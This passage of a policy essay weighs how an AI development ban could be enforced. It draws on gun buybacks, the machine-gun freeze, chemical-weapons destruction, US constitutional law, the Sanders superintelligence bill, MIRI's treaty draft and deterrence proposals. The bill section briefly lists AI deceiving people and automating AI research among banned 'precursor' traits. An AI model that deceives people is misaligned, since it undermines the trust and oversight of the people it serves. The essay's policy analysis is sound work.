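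Buybacks can increase demand. Reuter and Mouzos explain that a guaranteed price reduces the risk of buying a gun, since the owner can always sell it to the government, and that it may also encourage theft. Krueger's premium would increase demand if governments announced it while factories were still running, because traders could buy new chips to hand in. Stopping production first would prevent this, but owners might then hold out for a better offer.

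Officials would also have to define what they were buying. In Australia's gun buyback, owners surrendered guns that had been illegal before 1996 and many spare parts, and no one had planned for either. The Northern Territory spent A$460,000 on 22 aircraft cannons. The Australian National Audit Office found that states paid at least A$7.5 million for items the law didn't cover, and Parliament had to amend it afterwards.

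Queensland's law let owners remove "inoperable" guns from the register, and two dealers sold a substantial number of these, which people then reassembled in other states. A chip programme that exempted broken servers would create the same loophole.

### Slower buybacks

Australia's speed in 1996 depended on every government taking part. After a mass shooting at Bondi Beach in December 2025, the federal government announced another national buyback, but only New South Wales and the Australian Capital Territory joined. Xinhua's *Almost 2,000 guns surrendered in 1st month of buyback scheme* (2026) reports that owners in New South Wales surrendered 1,949 guns in the first month and applied to hand in another 8,946. The Hawkesbury Gazette's *NSW Gun Laws Tighten as Massive Buyback Looms* (2026) reports that the state hopes to remove up to 274,000 guns, so the surrendered guns and the applications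 together come to about 4% of that maximum. It is too early to judge the scheme, but a chip buyback could also start slowly if some countries stayed out.

Canada's programme has been delayed for years. The federal government banned more than 1,500 models of gun in May 2020 and has since expanded the list to over 2,500. It has repeatedly extended the amnesty that protects owners from prosecution, which now lasts until 90 days after the Supreme Court rules on a challenge to the ban. The Government of Yukon's *Yukon Government reminds Yukoners federal firearms amnesty extends beyond October 30* (2026) says the ruling is unlikely before mid-2027. Owners have surrendered only 41% of the banned "assault style" guns, according to Blacklock's Reporter's *Find 41% Of Banned Firearms* (2026).

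Companies with hundreds of billions of dollars of AI hardware could afford much longer court cases than Canadian gun owners could, and their chips would keep working during those cases. Destruction is quick only if governments can require owners to hand over or switch off their chips before the courts settle what they are owed.

Australia also never finished the system meant to supervise its remaining guns. The Australia Institute's *Briefing note on firearms in 2025* (2025) reports that the country still had no national firearms register almost 30 years after the 1996 agreement, and that thieves steal about 2,000 guns from legal owners each year. A programme that destroys only the most dangerous items leaves officials to supervise the rest permanently, and the same would be true if they scrapped data-centre chips but left gaming cards in circulation.

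### The American machine-gun freeze

The United States took an easier approach to machine guns. A federal law of May 1986 let civilians keep and sell those already lawfully registered but barred them from owning any others. Officials didn't have to search homes or compensate anyone, and they already had a register dating from the 1930s.

Forty years later, most of those guns still exist, because a well-kept gun can last for generations. With no new legal supply, prices have risen from a few thousand dollars at most to tens of thousands for popular models. A halt to chip production could likewise raise the price of existing chips, so a government might pay more if it bought them after the halt rather than before.

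People have also found ways around the freeze. Small devices that make an ordinary pistol fire automatically are cheap and easy to produce, and American police recovered more than 5,000 of them between 2017 and 2021. AI chips are much harder to make in secret, so a freeze on their production should be harder to get around.

The machine gun freeze supports the view that restricting new supply takes far less enforcement than removing what people already own. But the law could leave registered machine guns alone because there were few of them and each remained about as dangerous as before. AI chips have no comparable register, owners can combine thousands of them to train one model, and better methods make each chip more useful every year. Leaving the chips in private hands would therefore become riskier over time.

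### Destroying chemical weapons

One commenter on Krueger's essay thought bans on chemical and nuclear weapons had been far easier to enforce than limits on the number or type countries may have. Nuclear weapons are a doubtful example, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty let five states keep theirs, and Scher and colleagues note that India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired them anyway.

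Chemical weapons are a better test, because the convention that took effect in 1997 required every member to destroy its stocks. Eight states declared stocks, and Russia and the United States held most of them. They were supposed to finish by 2007, or 2012 with an extension, but Russia took until 2017 and the United States until July 2023. The American programme cost many times its early estimates, partly because the weapons were dangerous to handle and people living near the sites objected to incinerators.

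Chips would be much easier to destroy than chemical weapons, since a worker can safely put them through an industrial shredder. But chemical weapons were easier in other ways. Armed forces held them in a small number of depots, they had no civilian use, and their owners had mostly stopped wanting them. AI chips earn money for companies worldwide, so governments would face more resistance before destruction began, but fewer technical problems afterwards.

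The convention's record on hidden stocks is less encouraging. Libya declared chemical weapons in 2004, but after Muammar Gaddafi's fall in 2011 the new government found more that he had kept secret. Syria joined in 2013 and handed over its declared stockpile, yet the convention's investigators later blamed the Syrian government for several chemical attacks. Inspectors could confirm that a state had destroyed what it declared, but they couldn't be sure it had declared everything.

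Destroying chemical weapons didn't end the need for inspections either. Ordinary factories use some of the same chemicals that go into the weapons, so inspectors still visit more than 200 industrial sites in a normal year. Governments that dismantled the AI supply chain but kept making phones, cars and computers would need similar visits to chip factories for as long as the ban lasted.

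## Coercion at home and abroad

Most owners of AI chips would probably obey a ban, since most are companies with a lot to lose. The amount of force needed depends on the people and governments who refuse. A government can use courts and police against those who refuse inside its own country. If another state refuses, the last resort is to attack its data centres.

### The police-state argument

Matthew Barnett (not MIRI's Peter Barnett) argues in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023) that keeping up a pause for more than a few decades would plausibly take a "global police state". His reasoning starts from an estimate of how much computation the human brain does, which implies that about 10^24 FLOP should eventually be enough to train a human-level AI. That much computation cost around $1 million in 2023. The MIRI draft later set its upper training limit at the same number of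 FLOP.

Training also keeps getting cheaper. The price of computation has halved every two to three years since 1945, so if a ban raised the cost of hardware by 1,000%, ordinary progress might cancel the increase within a decade. Better algorithms come largely from small experiments and published ideas, so stopping algorithmic progress would mean policing what people write. Every country would have to take part, because one that refused could become enormously rich. Barnett points out that governments have failed to get rid of tax havens, even though the rewards for holding out there are much smaller. He thinks it might take war to force the holdouts to join.

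He also doubts that a pause would stay temporary. Germany's 2011 moratorium on nuclear power was supposed to last three months but became part of a permanent phase-out. Nobody knows how to prove that an AI system is safe, so a pause that waits for proof has no obvious end. The habits of a police state could also outlast the pause, as East German political culture outlasted the Berlin Wall.

The hardware half of this argument assumes that factories keep producing better chips. If governments closed the factories, hardware would become scarcer and more expensive. Algorithms could still improve, but if they became three times as efficient every year, it would take about ten years before a single gaming card could do a 2025 frontier training run. A fifty-year ban would therefore be much harder to enforce than a five-year ban, and Barnett is mainly talking about the longer one. He agrees that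 a police state would be better than an AI catastrophe if one were clearly imminent, but much of his disagreement with MIRI is over whether one is.

Belrose warns of permanent tyranny but refers readers to Barnett for the argument, so her warning adds little independent support. She also expects a pause to push research underground and into countries with looser rules, and illegal developers at home to rent hardware abroad.

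The blogger thedavidsj, who has advised the US government on chip export controls, explains why uranium is a poor model for controlling AI chips. Uranium has two main uses, bombs and electricity, so governments can monitor reactors without monitoring the people who use the electricity. An AI chip is a general-purpose machine, so to stop only the dangerous uses, officials have to monitor what people do with it. The blogger spent months looking for a technical way to avoid this and concluded that there probably isn't one.

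That objection seems too pessimistic about training. Slow connections between groups of chips would make large training runs impractical, and no one would have to read users' work. The objection is much stronger against controls on inference, because a model doing forbidden research can look the same from outside as one doing homework. It doesn't apply to Krueger's plan, which would leave no users to monitor.

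### Alexander's reply

In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander distinguishes a regulation's direct effects on the regulated product from the indirect effects of enforcing it on everyone else, such as the no-knock raids and stop-and-frisk searches that cocaine bans led to. He expects Plan A's rules to raise chip prices directly by perhaps a few per cent, while the price of computing power falls by 30% a year anyway. He expects almost no indirect effects, because the rules apply to a small number of large companies. He guesses that the AI chip industry would go from about the 50th percentile of American industries for burdensome regulation to about the 95th, based on his own impression, a chip expert's and an AI model's.

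Owners of phones and laptops would not need a licence. Plan A estimates that someone would have to link 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers to train one frontier model, which nobody could do secretly. If production of consumer devices were on course to roughly double, the plan would limit it with tradable permits or have manufacturers redesign the chips so that they couldn't train AI. At current growth rates, that would happen in the mid-2030s.

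Alexander admits that Plan A involves one real loss of freedom, a ban after 2030 on companies training new models that anyone can download. To keep the ban from concentrating power, the plan would require companies to publish their research methods. He worries that a less idealistic government could adopt the ban without the publication rule. His worry is close to thedavidsj's fear of what politicians would do in a period of democratic decline, although it doesn't involve surveillance.

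He also points out that the Trump administration introduced comparable rules in January 2026 and hardly anyone complained. To sell certain chips to China, chipmakers had to verify their customers' identities, certify their physical security, and send chips to an outside laboratory for testing. But the rules didn't apply to American companies buying chips for their own data centres, so the lack of protest is weak evidence of how people would react to inspectors at home.

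### Which hardware the rule covers

These writers disagree less than they seem to, because they have different hardware in mind.

| What the rule covers | Who has to obey | Likely means of enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Chip production | A few dozen factories and their suppliers | Licences and inspections |
| Clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents | About 200 sites, mostly belonging to large companies | Inspectors inside data centres |
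| Clusters above 16 | 5,000 to more than 100,000 sites | Compulsory registration, removal of chips, undercover officers |
| AI research | Thousands or tens of thousands of specialists | Interviews, limits on publishing, arrests |
| Home computers | Households everywhere | Limits built into new devices, or searches of homes |

Alexander is right about the first two rows, since governments already inspect slaughterhouses and nuclear plants this much and few people outside those industries notice. But Matthew Barnett is right about the last row, because no government could control every home computer without very intrusive powers.

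The MIRI draft falls in the third and fourth rows, which neither of them discusses much. Most people would never meet an inspector under it, but a university department with three servers would, and a machine-learning researcher could go to prison for publishing a paper. Unless its limits on research worked, the rule would have to move down the table as algorithms improved. A government might therefore have to restrict researchers in the 2020s to avoid searching homes in the 2040s.

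### What American law allows

American courts would make these measures harder to apply to people than to companies. Under the Fourth Amendment, officials usually need a warrant to search business premises, though a judge can issue one for routine safety inspections without evidence of a violation. The Supreme Court has allowed inspections without a warrant in a few closely regulated trades, including liquor, guns and mining, but in 2015 it refused to add hotels. Congress could try to add AI data centres, or make inspection a condition of a licence to run one. To search a home for chips, police would normally have to persuade a judge that they were likely to find evidence of a crime.

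The Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use. This covers movable goods as well as land. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled that the government had to pay raisin growers for the part of their crop it made them hand over. If the government confiscated chips and kept or used them, it would almost certainly owe the owners the chips' market value.

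The US government might not have to compensate owners if it ordered them to switch off their chips. In 1942 it ordered gold mines to close so that miners and equipment would be available for more useful wartime work. The mine owners sued for compensation and lost in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958), partly because the government had never taken possession of the mines.

American governments can sometimes even order owners to destroy their property without compensating them. Virginia once made landowners cut down red cedars that carried a disease of apple trees, and in *Miller v. Schoene* (1928) the Supreme Court ruled that the state didn't have to pay for the trees. A federal rule gave owners of bump stocks, devices that let a rifle fire almost like a machine gun, until March 2019 to destroy or surrender them. A federal appeals court rejected the owners' claim for compensation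 in 2021. The Supreme Court struck down the rule three years later, on grounds unrelated to compensation.

So whether to compensate chip owners, which might cost $500 billion to $1 trillion, is partly a political choice. The companies would have good arguments for compensation, since a chip is much less obviously harmful than a diseased tree, and they bought the hardware when the government was encouraging them to. When the government hasn't physically seized property, courts often weigh the owner's loss, what the owner could reasonably have expected, and the character of the government's action. Nobody can say how a court would rule on a data centre under that test. A government might prefer to pay anyway, because owners who expect no compensation have a strong reason to hide their chips.

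The dispute over money needn't delay the ban, because owners can generally sue for compensation after the government has taken their chips. A challenge to the ban itself could delay it. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court struck down President Truman's seizure of the country's steel mills because Congress hadn't authorised it. A president who tried to close data centres without a new law would risk the same result.

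Limits on research are the hardest to defend in court, because the First Amendment protects publishing and teaching. In 1979 the government persuaded a judge to block a magazine article about the design of the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information. A ban on papers about training efficiency would have to survive the same kind of challenge, even though the ideas in them are much less obviously dangerous.

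### The Sanders bill

Senator Bernie Sanders announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026, with Representative Greg Casar of Texas as a sponsor, MeriTalk reported. They introduced the full bill on 23 September. According to Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026), the bill would permanently forbid anyone to build or deploy superintelligence, defined as AI that either outperforms people at most kinds of mental work or could devise and carry out a plan to destroy humanity or strip it of power. The sponsors' earlier summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also included systems that only match human abilities across a broad range of tasks.

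The bill would also pause work on any system trained with at least 10^25 operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems. They would have to submit their plans before development and get final approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The department would also work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison, according to Cappelletti's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

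The pause is fairly mild in the hardware use it would restrict. Reaching the threshold of 10^25 FLOP would take about 320 H100-equivalents running for a year, so universities and small companies would rarely come near it. The threshold is ten times the upper limit in the MIRI draft, and DeepSeek-V3's training run would have fallen below it.

A much broader part of the bill would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying any system with even one of six "precursor" traits that could lead to superintelligence. The first is the ability to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. Others include helping to design weapons of mass destruction and deceiving people. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) notes that the sponsors say current models can automate research and hack into computers, so by their own account the bill would outlaw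 AI that people already use. The criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

The word "possess" could cause the most trouble for enforcement. Many freely downloadable models can deceive people, so everyone with a copy of one might be breaking the law, whatever hardware they own. Taken literally, a bill aimed at a few frontier companies would also cover people in the last row of the table. Prosecutors would presumably ignore most of them, but thedavidsj worries about officials having power they can use selectively.

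Cappelletti thinks the bill is unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, even though some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have endorsed it. The Alliance for Secure AI, which wants an enforceable deal with China, praised the sponsors but called for a more measured approach. The Senate version, S. 5493, will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Casar has said he wants a "skinny bill" in the next Congress that bans only recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI. He thinks it might attract some Republicans. It would apply to very few companies, but inspectors would need to know at all times what those companies' models were doing.

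### Protective actions

The MIRI draft lets members take "protective actions" against anyone credibly moving towards superintelligence, whether or not their government has signed. These actions would begin with sanctions, then escalate to cyberattacks, and then to seizing or disabling hardware. In extreme cases, members could destroy the hardware, the models and the development programme, while trying to limit other harm. Members suspected of cheating would first face inspections at 24 hours' notice.

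The early steps may be too slow against a state that already has many chips, because its breakout time could be as short as two months. Sanctions usually take years to change a government's mind, if they change it at all. Only cyberattacks and strikes would be fast enough, so the only choice left might be between using them and doing nothing. Destroying the chips beforehand would leave time for the milder steps.

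A strike would also have to come before training finished. Afterwards, bombing the building wouldn't remove copies of the model stored elsewhere.

MIRI cites North Korea and Iran as precedents. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, built nuclear weapons and is now under heavy sanctions. Foreign governments have repeatedly sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme, and Israel and the United States bombed it in June 2025. These cases show that states will use force to stop a dangerous technology, but North Korea still got its weapons. A ban on superintelligence would fail completely if even one country evaded it in the same way.

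International law would also complicate enforcement against countries outside the agreement. States that join can consent to its penalties in advance, but a treaty doesn't bind countries that never signed it. The UN Charter allows force only in self-defence or with the approval of the Security Council, where five countries have a veto. Members of the agreement would probably claim self-defence, on the grounds that a superintelligence built anywhere threatens everyone, but a government that didn't believe in the threat would consider the attack unprovoked.

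### Countries that stay out

Scher and colleagues want a halt to cover every country eventually, but MIRI argues that the agreement could work before then. If the United States, China and their close allies joined, no other country could make state-of-the-art AI chips. The coalition would refuse to sell these chips to countries outside the agreement and would check that they weren't renting computing power from its members. Governments that joined would get access to supervised clusters and help with the cost of monitoring, while the rest would face import bans on their AI services.

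Members would also forbid their citizens to fund, teach, host, publish or otherwise assist banned research anywhere in the world, and a researcher who moved abroad to continue it would risk arrest. MIRI considers this essential because so few people can advance frontier AI that a handful of emigrants could make a large difference.

MIRI accepts that countries with very large numbers of chips have to join, but the threshold may be lower than that suggests. About 16,000 H100-equivalents running for a year could match 2025's largest training run. A country that didn't already have them could have bought them for $400 million to $480 million, at $25,000 to $30,000 each, which dozens of governments could afford.

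MIRI expects outsiders' hardware to wear out, and it will, but slowly. MIRI also expects that a country with little computing power would need many years to make up the difference through better algorithms. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a country with 1,000 chips would match what 16,000 chips can do today in about two and a half years, though a small, isolated research community would probably progress more slowly.

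The coalition's claim therefore holds for most countries, because they have almost no chips. For the rest, it depends on persuasion or force. If large clusters are distributed in the same way as computing power, about 36 of the world's roughly 200 (18%) were outside the United States and China at the end of 2025. Diplomats could deal with that few one at a time. Many are probably in countries that trade heavily with both powers and would find it hard to refuse them.

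A member that decided to withdraw would be harder to handle. The draft gives a withdrawing state 12 months to help neutralise its clusters, and protective actions would still apply to it afterwards. If that state were the United States or China, it isn't clear who would carry out those actions.

### Deterrence without a treaty

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who now leads Meta's AI work, propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one power tried to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, and the threat of sabotage would deter each side from trying. Rivals might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs, and could end by bombing data centres. The paper recommends building large data centres away from cities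 so that an attack would kill fewer people.

This approach requires no inspectors in rival countries and no agreement about permitted uses. It is also much less restrictive than a ban, because companies could keep training better models as long as no government thought a rival was about to gain a decisive lead.

Nuclear deterrence works partly because a missile launch is unmistakable and the victim can retaliate afterwards. An AI project gives no such signal, and it may be too late to retaliate once the project succeeds, so a rival has to attack early, using intelligence about a training run that may look like any other. Attacking American or Chinese data centres would also mean attacking a nuclear power. Governments would have good reason to hesitate, and a developer who expected them to would not be deterred.

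A treaty with inspections would make such attacks less likely, because governments could rely on inspection findings instead of guesswork, but any attacks that still happened would be no less dangerous.

### Would the major powers agree?

In June 2026, Anthropic said the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier AI. The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, responded that the United States, China, Russia, India, Israel and the European Union don't trust each other enough to stop, and wouldn't want foreigners inspecting their most advanced hardware and software. The group thinks each would have a strong incentive to cheat, and that if inspectors caught a large state cheating, the others would have no way to force it to comply.

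The group argues that better verification wouldn't change this, citing its own attempt to set up a neutral international body to identify who was behind cyberattacks. The people involved knew what the body should do but couldn't get rival governments to commit to it.

The point about force is hard to answer, because no coalition can compel the United States or China to give up AI without unacceptable consequences. A full ban therefore needs their consent both to begin and to last. The point about inspection is weaker. Sanders cites the arms talks between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev as his model. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, Soviet inspectors lived beside a rocket plant in Utah while Americans did the same at Votkinsk in Russia. But those inspectors were watching for missiles that both sides had already agreed to scrap, whereas an AI inspector would be inside an industry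 that both sides hope to profit from. The treaty also collapsed in 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of breaking it.

The US government opposes such measures in late 2026. President Trump rejected international regulation of AI in his speech to the UN General Assembly on 22 September (AFP, *Trump rejects international regulation of AI*, 2026). According to Roll Call, he repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said that whoever wins superintelligence wins. Xi Jinping visited the White House the same week, and AI safety was expected to be central to the talks. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, called for an agreement on basic inspections and safety standards, which is much less than a halt.

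In November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing the risks of AI, but he has no power to impose one.

Public opinion is more favourable to slowing down. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety even if development went more slowly. In another 2025 survey, by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for restrictions, 64% said that superhuman AI shouldn't be developed until it was proven safe, or at all. But voters who want AI to slow down may still object to police removing servers from a local university, let alone to an air strike. Concern about data centres may be easier to turn into law. In a poll that Cappelletti cites, 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental effects by September 2026, up from 41% a year earlier.

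### The force behind a supply restriction

A limit on new chips needs far less coercion at home. A company that can't get an export licence keeps its chips and can sell them to someone else, so it has little claim to compensation. Officials don't have to enter its customers' buildings. Only smugglers and those who help them face prison, as in the Supermicro case. Sanders's other proposal, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), would halt construction of new data centres until Congress passed laws to protect the public from AI. Existing data centres could stay open, and the government would seize nothing. He introduced it in March, and the Senate sent it to its commerce committee.

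A worldwide halt to production would be harsher than an export limit. Nvidia would lose most of its business, and its shareholders would lose far more. The company might still have no right to compensation, since the gold-mine owners had none, but it would certainly sue. ASML and TSMC would need orders from their own governments. The United States could press those governments by using rules that extend its export controls to foreign products made with American technology. That would also be coercion, but of allies, through paperwork and lost trade.

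Restricting chip supplies can also provoke economic retaliation. In October 2025, soon after the United States had tightened its export rules, China announced broad new controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for products ranging from cars to missiles. China suspended the controls the following month as part of a truce.

A halt to chip production and a full ban on AI development differ most in how governments can treat a country that refuses to cooperate. If China kept its chip factories running during a halt elsewhere, other governments could object, impose sanctions, or put up with it, because China makes too few chips to undo the slowdown. Under a full ban, a single country that kept training larger models would defeat the ban's purpose, and the others would have to decide whether to attack it.
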